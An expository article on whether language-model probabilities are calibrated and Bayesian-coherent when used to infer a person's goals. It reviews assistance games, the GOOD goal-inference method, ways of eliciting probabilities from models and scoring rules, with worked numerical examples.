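# Calibration and Bayesian coherence of language-model probabilities in goal inference

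## Inferring a person's goals with a language model

Goal inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they say and do. A pharmacist does it when a customer asks for "something for a headache", and a software assistant has to do it whenever a request leaves something unspecified. The standard statistical approach is Bayesian. The assistant keeps a list of goal hypotheses (descriptions, usually a sentence each, of what the person might want), assigns each one a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. Designers used to write the list by hand, but several research groups now get both the list and the probabilities from a large language model. The model can propose goals that no designer anticipated and rate how plausible each one is, but the method is sound only if those ratings behave like probabilities.

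### From next words to the probability of a remark

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the opening "so long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

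The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents this chain rule as the basis of language modelling. The model in Jurafsky and Martin's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and, after "all", gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This is a token probability, meaning the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text as the continuation of a prompt.

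Token probabilities shrink fast with length. A remark of twenty tokens, each with probability one half, comes out at about one in a million. For goal inference the absolute size hardly matters, because the useful information lies in how the number changes when the prompt changes. If the prompt describes a person who wants cocoa, the remark "I'd like something sweet" should be more probable than if the prompt describes a person who wants noodles. (Token probability is only one of several ways to read a probability off a model; another is to ask the model to write down a number.)

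### Assistance games and the trouble with fixed lists

An assistance game is a formal model of an assistant that helps a person whose goal it must infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the formulation that much later work builds on. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human observes the goal that determines the reward. In the paper's example, a robot that watches someone make morning coffee should learn that this person wants coffee, and should not come to want coffee itself.

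The robot starts with a prior, the probability of each goal before the latest evidence, and updates it after each human action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is an optimal pair of strategies for the human and the robot that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about the goal. The robot can therefore discard the rest of the history and keep everything it has learned about the person as one set of probabilities, but an error in those probabilities can affect every later action.

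How much an action reveals depends on how the person chooses actions. Someone who wants the robot to understand their goal may do a task the slow way because it is more informative. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states this formally. The robot's new belief depends on the person's whole policy, because the policy determines how probable the observed action was under each goal. In conversation, the policy is how the person phrases things. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so it is an obvious candidate for predicting that phrasing.

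In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report that earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Their own assistant helps players build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are around 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Every goal is still an arrangement of blocks on a grid, and the houses come from an existing dataset. Goals in open conversation have no such fixed format. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) note that people's goals are often ambiguous, hard to articulate, or outside any fixed set. For example, a designer of a grocery assistant might think of "chocolate cake" and "gluten-free cake" but miss the customer who wants a lavender cake with edible flowers.

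A missing goal does more harm than it might seem to, because the calculation doesn't show that the goal is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that methods of this kind infer which hypothesis might be correct but never test whether any of them is. The earlier *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives a physical example. A woman pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther from her body, but the robot's objective can't represent distance from her. The robot updates anyway and learns something she did not intend.

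One remedy is to propose goals as evidence arrives and then weigh them, as *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) does for goals inferred from actions. A language model can be used in the same way during a conversation, with Bayes' rule giving each goal's weight.

### Bayes' rule, worked once

Write *g* for a goal hypothesis and *u* for what the person says. The likelihood P(*u* | *g*) is the probability of that remark if the goal hypothesis were true. The posterior P(*g* | *u*) is the probability of the goal hypothesis after the remark. Bayes' rule connects them:

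$$P(g \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every goal on the list and makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose the list holds two goals, "cocoa" and "noodles", each with a prior of 0.5, and the person asks for "something sweet". The likelihood of that remark is 0.08 if the person wants cocoa and 0.02 if they want noodles. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.04 and 0.01, so the posterior for cocoa is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80. The two likelihoods need not add up to one, because each is the probability of the same remark under a different goal. Of the people who want cocoa, 8% would say exactly this and the other 92% would say something else.

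The rule becomes simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses:

$$\log\frac{P(g_1 \mid u)}{P(g_2 \mid u)} = \log\frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} + \log\frac{P(u \mid g_1)}{P(u \mid g_2)}$$

Even odds correspond to log-odds of 0. The remark is four times as probable under cocoa, so it adds log 4, about 1.39 in natural logarithms. This gives odds of four to one, which is again a probability of 0.80. The remark adds the same amount whatever the prior. With a prior of 0.10 for cocoa, the posterior would be 0.31. Each further remark adds its own log-likelihood ratio, as long as the likelihoods take into account what the person has already said. Starting from even odds, a second remark with the same four-to-one ratio would raise the probability of cocoa to 0.94.

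None of this is controversial when there are few possible goals and the probabilities are known. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to intents stated in plain language, but note that nobody can list every intent and that trustworthy priors and robust likelihoods may be lacking. They add that token probabilities could supply both the priors and the likelihoods, but often change with typos and text length, which have no bearing on meaning.

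### GOOD: likelihoods from role-play

GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue) is a method from a group at MIT that takes the likelihood from token probabilities all the same. The version in Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, dates from 2024 and early 2025 and formed Rachel Ma's master's thesis. Each round of conversation goes like this:

1. The assistant asks a question and the person replies. In the experiments OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote both sides, playing the person from a short profile, for instance someone with a gluten allergy who wants to bake a chocolate cake.
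2. For each goal on the list, the program prompts Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to role-play a person who has that goal. It then reads off how probable the actual reply was, token by token, given the conversation so far.
3. One entry on the list is an "Unspecified" goal, for which the prompt asks the model to role-play a person without naming any goal. If this entry makes the reply most probable, the program asks a language model for new goals and computes the likelihoods again.
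4. The program removes goals that a language model marks as irrelevant or unsafe, along with goals that stay at the bottom of the ranking for several rounds.
5. GPT-4o-mini chooses actions, such as searching the shop's inventory or adding an item to the cart, on the basis of the most likely goals. The loop stops when the person declares the task complete, or after 20 rounds.

The Unspecified goal, for which the model role-plays the person without being given a goal, helps detect when the person's goal is missing from the list. Suppose the person asks for "something refreshing" when the list contains only cocoa and noodles. If the remark has probability 0.001 under cocoa and 0.00001 under noodles, Bayes' rule gives cocoa 99%, although neither goal explains the remark. The remark's probability when nothing is known about the person should be an average of its probabilities under all the goals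 people have, weighted by how common each goal is. If that average is higher than the remark's probability under every listed goal, some unlisted goal must make the remark more likely than any listed goal does. The argument holds only if the model's answer to the no-goal prompt is such an average of its answers to the prompts with goals, and nothing in the method guarantees this.

The thesis handles the prior less well. It states Bayes' rule in full, but its pseudocode ranks goals by likelihood and carries no probabilities over from one round to the next. It also rescales the likelihoods to add up to one, which turns 0.08 and 0.02 into 0.80 and 0.20. These are the right posteriors if the goals start out equally probable, but in the next round they don't. If the assistant then asks about size, the person might answer "a small one, please", which is equally probable under cocoa and noodles.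 Bayes' rule leaves cocoa at 0.80, since the reply doesn't change the log-odds. A ranking based only on the latest reply puts the two goals level, and the earlier "something sweet" remains only as text in the prompt.

The thesis is also imprecise about what the program adds up. It describes a sum of "logits", which are strictly a model's raw scores before conversion into probabilities, but elsewhere calls the same sum a log-likelihood. Bayes' rule needs the logarithms of probabilities. A sum of raw scores can differ from a sum of log probabilities by an amount that changes with the prompt, and so with the goal.

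Ma and colleagues tested the likelihood step by itself on multiple-choice questions with five answers each. GPT-4o-mini wrote four rephrasings of every answer, giving 20 goals per question. The original wording of the correct answer served as the remark, and the program succeeded if it ranked any of that answer's four rephrasings first. It succeeded 94.4% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 88.3% with the 70-billion-parameter version, where guessing would give 20%. Adding the Unspecified goal lowered each model's score by less than two percentage points. This is good evidence that token probabilities can identify the goal behind a sentence, at least when the sentence is a close paraphrase of the goal. But the score depends only on which goal ranks first, so a correct goal ranked first with a probability of 0.06 counts the same as one ranked first with 0.99.

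The tests of the complete assistant measure the probabilities even less directly. Raters scored the final shopping cart, or the list of a simulated robot's actions, against the simulated person's profile, so a wrong probability affects the score only if it changes the cart or the actions. Human raters scored GOOD significantly higher than a variant that asked a language model directly for the most likely goal. They did not score it significantly higher than a variant that had no goal list and acted on the conversation itself, but with 13 human evaluations for groceries and 19 for the robot, only a large difference was likely to be detected.

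### GOOD: win rates from comparisons

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) later gave the method a formal setting, and a 2026 revision tests it on newer models. In an open-universe assistance game, the person's set of goals changes during the interaction, and its size is not fixed in advance. In the paper's example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", refines this to "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and adds "don't buy dairy" when the assistant asks if there is anything else to consider. Each hypothesis is now a list of goals, and the reward is the number of active goals the assistant satisfies.

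The program also gets its numbers differently. It draws 30% of the possible pairs of hypotheses and asks a model which of the two better represents what the person wants, given the conversation. The model may also answer that both are equally likely or equally unlikely. If it chooses one, the program adds 2 to the winner's win score and 2 to the loser's loss score. A tie adds 1 to both win scores if both seem likely, or 1 to both loss scores if both seem unlikely. A "Baseline" entry represents goals not yet on the list. Because this procedure needs only written answers, it runs on OpenAI's closed GPT models, whereas the role-play version needed an open model that exposes its token scores.

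A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion, turns the scores into a belief. With α equal to the win score plus 1 and β equal to the loss score plus 1, the estimated win rate is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{with variance} \qquad \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

The assistant treats a hypothesis as certain enough to act on if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. Three clear wins and no losses are enough because each clear win counts twice. They give an α of 7 and a β of 1, so the mean is 0.875 and the variance is about 0.012. If each win counted once, the mean after three wins would be 0.80, and the hypothesis would need five wins to pass.

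A win rate of 0.875 estimates how often a hypothesis would beat another from the current list, not the posterior probability that it is true. Adding a few absurd hypotheses raises the win rates of the sensible ones, even if the person has said nothing new. Under Bayes' rule, a new hypothesis can only take probability away from the others. Two strong candidates that tie with each other and beat all the rest can both have win rates above 0.85. This is not necessarily a contradiction, since two lists of goals may both describe the same person, but it means that the win rates do not divide a total probability of 1 among rival explanations. The method also directly compares how well the hypotheses fit the conversation, without separate estimates of the prior and likelihood.

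The comparisons rank goals well. On 30 multiple-choice questions, again with 20 rephrased goals, they ranked the correct answer first every time. Asking GPT-5.4-mini for the most likely goal succeeded on 58.9%, and asking it for a probability distribution over the goals succeeded on 61.1%. In a harder variant, a model had to generate ten goals from the question, and the comparisons could not recover the correct goal if it was not among them. Their accuracy fell to 33.3%, no better than answering from the full question (36.7%).

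Ma and colleagues came closest to testing the probabilities when they varied the two thresholds for one simulated shopper and compared the quality and cost of the outcomes. They chose thresholds of 0.85 and 0.02 from the results, which show where a cut-off works well for that shopper. Neither version of GOOD addresses whether hypotheses with a mean of 0.85 are right 85% of the time. The multiple-choice questions have known answers, so this could have been counted.

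### Calibration and coherence

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the goal hypotheses to which it gives a probability of 70% are true, and likewise at every other level. It is coherent if its probabilities are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. The probabilities of goals that exclude each other and cover every possibility must sum to one, and "wants tea with milk" cannot be more probable than "wants tea". The model's posterior must follow by Bayes' rule from its own prior and likelihood, and two wordings of the same question, with the same information, must get the same answer. A researcher can test coherence from the model's answers alone, but testing calibration also requires knowing what people actually wanted.

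A model can be coherent but badly calibrated. Suppose half of an airline's customers want the cheapest flight, but a model starts every conversation with a prior of 0.9 that the customer does. The customer then picks the cheapest of several flights. The model correctly assigns this choice a probability of 0.8 if the customer wants the cheapest flight and 0.4 if the customer cares about something else. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.72 / 0.76, or about 0.95, that the customer wants the cheapest flight, but this is true of only two in three customers who make this choice. The model's odds were nine times too high before the choice (nine to one instead of one to one), and correct updating leaves them nine times too high after it (eighteen to one instead of two to one).

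A model's probabilities can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose half of an assistant's users want tea 90% of the time, and the other half want it 10% of the time. With one wording of the question, the model answers 0.5 for everyone. These answers are calibrated, because users want tea on half of all occasions. With another wording, the model answers 0.9 for each frequent tea drinker and 0.1 for everyone else, and these answers are calibrated too. Yet for any particular user, the model has given two different probabilities to the same proposition on the same information, which is incoherent. A calibration check on either wording would not detect this. The choice of wording still affects decisions, since an assistant that must decide without asking will be wrong half the time if it has only the 0.5, and one time in ten if it has the 0.9 and the 0.1.

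## Which number counts as the model's probability

There are several ways to get the probability of a goal from a language model. Suppose a person asks for "something hot, please", and an assistant needs the probability that they want tea. The assistant could use the model's token probability for the phrase "The person wants tea". It could list the possible goals as A, B and C and read off the probability of each letter, or ask the model to write down a percentage. It could ask the model a hundred times what the person wants and count the answers. It could also ask the model which of two goals fits better, and repeat this for other pairs. In experiments, these methods often give different numbers.

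| Number | What it measures | Access needed | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of a phrase | How probable that exact wording is after the prompt | The probability of every token in a given text | Depends on length and on how many other wordings exist |
| Probability of an option letter | How probable "A" or "B" is as the next token | The probabilities of a few top tokens | Favours some positions; may not match the written answer |
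| Stated confidence | The number the model writes when asked | One written reply | Often too high; varies between runs |
| Frequency over samples | How often the model gives each answer | Many written replies | Changes with the sampling settings; may collapse onto one answer |
| Pairwise judgment | Which of two goals the model prefers | One written reply per pair | Gives an order without the size of the difference |

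Access often settles the choice. According to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), some commercial services return a limited number of log-probabilities and others return none. A short list of the most probable tokens is usually enough for option letters. It is not enough to score a person's actual remark, because any word in the remark may be too improbable to make the list. (Researchers can also decode beliefs from a model's internal activations, which requires the model itself.)

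### Scoring a goal by its wording

A model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and the same goal can be worded in many ways. Suppose that after "The person wants", a model gives "tea" a probability of 0.25, "a cup of tea" 0.20, "some tea" 0.15 and "coffee" 0.40. The wordings of tea have a total probability of 0.60, but a program that compares only "tea" with "coffee" will choose coffee.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the problem. One of its examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". The model also assigns probability to "Bathtub", which is not an option, and that leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

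*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss by subtracting the probability of each option's listed wording from the total probability of all its wordings, then summing over the options. In the tea example this is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, since coffee loses nothing. The competition cannot change the winner if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Here the gap is only 0.15, so it can. A Bayesian assistant also needs the right odds. If "tea" had probability 0.55, other wordings of tea 0.25 and "coffee" 0.20, the competition could not change the winner, but the listed wordings would give tea odds of 2.75 to one instead of four to one.

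A related problem is that a string's probability shrinks with length, so the extra words in "a cup of tea" lower its probability without adding anything to the goal. Part of this penalty is legitimate, since "tea with oat milk" is a narrower goal than "tea" and should be less probable. A common correction averages the log-probability over the tokens, which removes the legitimate part too. If the four tokens of "tea with oat milk" have probabilities 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, their product is 0.056, but the averaged score corresponds to 0.49. The narrower goal then scores higher than "tea" at 0.25, which is incoherent.

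Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing the phrase's probability after the full question by its probability after a short generic prompt:

$$\frac{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{question})}{P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{generic prompt})}$$

Dividing a phrase's probability in context by its probability without that context compensates for rarity, because a rare phrase has a small denominator. With the largest GPT-3 model, this score was best or tied for best on 62.5% of the datasets tested, against 18.75% for the length-averaged score. However, it does not give the probability of a goal. By Bayes' rule, a posterior divided by its prior is proportional to the likelihood, so an assistant that used this ratio as its posterior would ignore how common each goal is.

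### Scoring the remark under each goal

Bayes' rule uses the probability of the remark given the goal, which avoids most of the trouble. The remark has the same tokens and length under every goal, and only the prompt before it changes. "Tea" and "a cup of tea" can both make "something hot, please" probable, because a high probability under one doesn't lower the probability under the other.

Holtzman and colleagues showed this by reversing questions about cause and effect. Asked why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the first roughly 55 times as probable if the logarithms are natural. When they instead scored "the bar closed" after each explanation, its log-probability was about −12 both times. Reversing the questions did not always improve accuracy. The largest GPT-3 scored 83.6% on the reversed questions and 85.2%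 on the originals using plain probability. The reversed sentences may have been less natural.

GOOD scores the person's reply this way. An assistant without access to token probabilities can instead ask the model how typical the remark would be. Paraphrases can still distort the probabilities if they are listed as separate goals. With equal priors on "tea", "a cup of tea" and "coffee", tea starts with two thirds of the probability, and a remark that fits all three equally doesn't change that. The program has to merge the duplicates or divide one prior between them.

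Averaging log-probabilities over tokens is also a mistake here. Suppose a twenty-token remark is four times as probable under tea as under coffee. Averaging replaces that ratio with its twentieth root, about 1.07. From even odds, the posterior for tea would then be 0.52 instead of 0.80.

Rescaling the likelihoods so that they add up to one over the goals does no such damage within a single update. Write *S* for the sum of the likelihoods over the list. Then

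$$\frac{\frac{P(u \mid g)}{S}\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} \frac{P(u \mid g')}{S}\,P(g')} = \frac{P(u \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

because *S* is the same for every goal and cancels. But *S* also shows how well the list as a whole explains the remark. Likelihoods of 0.00008 and 0.00002 rescale to the same values as 0.08 and 0.02, so a program that keeps only the rescaled values cannot notice that the list may lack the person's goal. GOOD's "Unspecified" entry partly makes up for this.

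### Option letters and their positions

If the prompt lists the goals as lettered options, a single token stands for each goal, so neither the goal's length nor its paraphrases directly affect the score. The program reads the letters' probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does for questions with four options. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used letters in *BayesBench*'s tests of belief updating to avoid ambiguity from alternative phrasings. They caution that the result can still vary with the format of the question and is not a direct readout of the model's belief.

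The first token of a reply may have little to do with the answer. A model might begin with "My", as in "My answer is C", or start to refuse. In tests of instruction-tuned models, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers and depended more than those answers did on the position of the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust than first-token probabilities to changes in the question. The two were about equally robust when the first token matched the written answer, which happened with only one of the models tested, Mistral.

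A model with position bias favours options in certain positions, such as whichever is listed as A. Samanta and colleagues correct for this by asking the question as many times as there are options, moving every goal along one position each time. Suppose the model's unbiased probabilities would be 0.50 for cocoa, 0.30 for noodles and 0.20 for tea, and that position A adds 0.10 while position C subtracts 0.10.

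| Order (A, B, C) | Cocoa | Noodles | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa, noodles, tea | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tea, cocoa, noodles | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Noodles, tea, cocoa | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Each goal appears in each position once across the queries. The probabilities add up to one in every order, so the position effects must add up to zero and cancel in the average. Five options need five queries, whereas trying every order would take 120.

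The proof assumes that a position adds a fixed amount of probability, but a position may instead multiply the odds. Suppose the unbiased probabilities of two goals are 0.90 and 0.10, and standing at A makes a goal's odds four times as high. The likelier goal then gets 0.97 at A and 0.69 at B, which average to 0.83. In this case, averaging the logarithms of each goal's probabilities and then rescaling gives exactly 0.90. Rotating the options does not help if the bias depends on their content.

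### Written numbers, repeated samples and comparisons

Asking the model for a percentage works with any model that can write. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that stated confidence is often too high. It cites the theoretical explanation that tests marking answers only right or wrong reward a model for guessing but not for expressing uncertainty. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) supplied the answers themselves and found that stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Stated confidence also changed with the spelling or form of a correct answer.

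Instead of asking a model to state a probability, one can ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, compared the two methods by asking Llama-3.3-70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly, given a list of 300 airports. When they asked for a single destination 300 times, 97% of the answers were Chicago O'Hare and the other 3% were Chicago Midway. When they asked for a probability distribution, the model's replies covered 34 destinations. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a forecaster who thinks O'Hare is the most likely destination, at 20%, should name it every time if asked for a best guess. The wider distribution is more useful to a Bayesian assistant, but it may still be inaccurate.

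Counts also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. Temperature *T* raises every ratio of token probabilities to the power 1/*T*, so a ratio of 4 to 1 at temperature 1 becomes 16 to 1 at 0.5 and 1,024 to 1 at 0.2. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) suggest temperature 1, the value typically used in training, with no cut-off that excludes improbable tokens. Rare goals still take many samples to measure. If the model would name a goal 1% of the time, a hundred samples have a 37% chance of missing it.

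A model's written probabilities can also differ from its token probabilities when it makes a choice. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) derived demand curves, which show how purchases change with price, from the token probabilities at the moment a model chose a product. Asking the model to state its choice probabilities instead produced a markedly different curve.

The later version of GOOD uses pairwise judgments, so the model's reply contains no numbers. However, tea beats coffee whether the model's probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.99 and 0.01. The judgments must at least be transitive, so if tea beats coffee and coffee beats cocoa, tea should beat cocoa. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that larger models violate transitivity less often, though that evidence concerns the models' own preferences.

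### The same evidence under different prompts

Whichever method a researcher chooses, the number also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang isolated this effect by keeping the answer fixed. Five open models answered questions from four datasets, giving a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The researchers then computed the token score of the same guess after different prompts, averaging over tokens to remove the effect of length. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the guess.

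The ranking of the answers also changed. The token score was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 56.8% of the time after the bare question and 75.7% of the time after the original prompt. The figure for stated confidence was 70.2%, better than the token score after the bare question but worse than the token score after the original prompt. The better method clearly switched in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt. One reason may be that a token score partly measures whether the model would write those words in reply to that prompt. Under the original prompt, answers generated from it scored 0.187 higher than answers the same model had given to a different prompt.

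Lei and Cooper (*Elicitation Matters*, May 2026) reported a similar dependence when models infer something from a few observations. They showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height elsewhere. The wording of the prompt acted like a prior. With the same observed points, naming the correct family of curves improved predictions across several models, and naming a wrong family made them worse.

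Lei and Cooper also compared asking about each location separately with asking for all the heights in one reply. In one test with two observed points and 50 repetitions per condition, some prompts included a warning that many curves could fit the data. With separate questions, the warning widened the spread of the predictions, while an irrelevant warning about food changed little. The warning had much less effect when all the heights came in a single reply. Each number was then conditioned on the numbers before it, so the curves were more internally consistent but less faithful to the observations. A model could also assign high probability to every token in a reply and still produce a different curve on the next run. When GPT-4o's predictions guided a search for the best point on a test function, separate questions led to better results.

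These experiments used numerical curves and answers given without reasoning, so they do not show how large the effect is for goals. But an assistant also has to choose whether to ask for the probability of each goal separately or for all of them at once, and it cannot assume that both methods give the same prior.

### Are token probabilities the model's credences?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Imran and colleagues use the total probability of a phrase's tokens as the model's credence, but say it is unclear whether this is an accurate proxy for the beliefs relevant to action. The argument for treating token probabilities as credences can be set out in four premises:

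1. The model gives every possible continuation of a prompt a definite probability.
2. Some continuations affirm a proposition, and their probability is the probability the model gives to the proposition.
3. This number does not depend on arbitrary choices of wording or settings.
4. The number guides what the model does, as a person's credence guides what they do.

Nobody disputes that the model computes probabilities for continuations. The difficulty, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) puts it, is that they concern the next token, whereas credences concern whole propositions. Keeling and Street test three ways of connecting the two. The probability of "Yes" after a question is too narrow, since "yes" and "absolutely" also affirm it. Adding up all the affirmative words is better, but some probability always goes to irrelevant words such as "triangle". Dividing by the total for affirmative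 and negative words removes these:

$$\text{credence} = \frac{P(\text{affirmative words})}{P(\text{affirmative words}) + P(\text{negative words})}$$

This leaves out words such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the proposition. If "Yes" has probability 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. Allowing only two answers could avoid the problem, but the result would describe the model's behaviour under that restriction.

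The model's probabilities do not meet the requirement that the number be independent of wording. Keeling and Street point out that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities, and Kim and Kang measured how large such shifts can be. Averaging over many wordings would reduce the variation, but someone would still have to choose the wordings. This is a smaller problem for practical use than for the philosophical claim, because an assistant can fix one prompt and one formula and test the resulting numbers for calibration, whether or not they are credences.

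A different objection applies to the premise about action. A model trained to predict text learns what a text would say, which may differ from what the model would act on. After "He wrote on the flat-earth forum that the earth is", a good predictor gives "flat" a high probability, but we can't infer from this how it would plan a flight. The objection matters most for priors. Holtzman and colleagues note that language models learn what people are likely to write, which differs from what is likely to be true, and people may seldom write about their most ordinary wants. The objection matters less for likelihoods, because the task there is to predict what someone would say.

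The evidence linking probabilities to decisions is stronger for stated probabilities. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each case, some about probabilities and some about decisions, and tested whether a single underlying number could predict the answers. For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power obtained from all the other answers together. This supports using a strong model's stated probability to predict its choices, but the result does not extend to the token probability of a phrase.

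Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, weakens the case for using token probabilities. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions to school mathematics problems with different first tokens. Before tuning, Gemma4-31B was right 70% of the time with its most probable first token and 55% with its twentieth most probable. After tuning, it gave the most probable token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, yet it was almost equally accurate with either, so the ratio of three million to one reflected a habit of phrasing. A tuned model that plays a shopper may likewise give too much probability to polite, complete sentences, and so too little to a real shopper's abrupt reply, whatever the shopper's goal. This bias cancels in Bayes' rule if it is equal across goals, but nothing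 ensures that it is.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) counts different wordings of the same answer as one answer. On this measure, models without instruction tuning were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated.

Reasoning changes which probability the program reads. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the probability of an answer *a* after both the question *x* and a particular passage of reasoning *r*. The probability given the question alone is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

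$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the model's reasoning favours tea in 70% of runs and the alternative in the rest, and the answer agrees with the reasoning with probability 0.99. A single run will give a probability of 0.99 for either tea or the alternative, while the average for tea across runs is about 0.70. The probabilities a model states also depend on the reasoning that precedes them. Smolin and Wilder sampled several passages of reasoning for each case from Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, and asked for several probabilities after each passage. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case came from differences between the passages. An assistant that lets the model reason should therefore average over several independent runs, because asking again after the same reasoning does not reduce that half of the variation.

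## Calibration of the priors and likelihoods

Testing calibration requires a set of predictions and a record of which ones came true. Suppose an assistant makes ten predictions of the form "this person wants X", and six turn out true. The table shows scores for three possible versions of this assistant.

| Version | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
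| A | 0.9 for five predictions (three true), 0.6 for the other five (three true) | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.9 for the six true ones, 0.1 for the four false ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the *N* predictions into bins *B* of similar probability. In each bin it compares the average probability with the share of predictions that came true, and it weights the gaps by the size of the bin:

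$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share true in } B_m - \text{average probability in } B_m\bigr|$$

Version A's predictions at 0.9 came true 60% of the time, a gap of 0.3, and its predictions at 0.6 have no gap. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.15. A reliability diagram plots the share of predictions that came true against the predicted probability, and perfect calibration lies on the diagonal. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. The log score is the average negative log of the probability the assistant gave to what happened. Lower values are better for the ECE, the Brier score and the log score.

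Version B has an ECE of 0 but is useless for choosing between goals, because it gives every goal the same probability. Version C has an ECE of 0.10 but separates true goals from false ones perfectly. C does far better on both the Brier and log scores, because they depend on this separation as well as on calibration.

They also have a property that makes them suitable for training. Suppose a goal hypothesis is true with probability *p* and the assistant states *q*. Its expected Brier score is

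$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule. If *p* is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24 and stating 0.9 gives 0.33. The plain absolute difference is not proper. With *p* at 0.6, its expected value is 0.48 for the honest answer and 0.40 for a stated probability of 1, so exaggeration pays. The log score is proper too, but it has no upper limit: an assistant that gives the true goal a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty. That severity suits Bayesian inference, where a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the person says.

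### Goals have no answer key

Most published calibration figures come from questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, so researchers can mark the answers and compare accuracy with the model's stated probabilities. In goal inference, the right probability depends on who uses the assistant. When a customer asks for "a coffee", a model that gives a 0.7 probability that they want milk is calibrated in a café where 70% of customers take milk, but 40 points too high in one where 30% do. Good calibration on trivia is little evidence of calibration in either café, which has to be measured with data from the people the assistant will serve.

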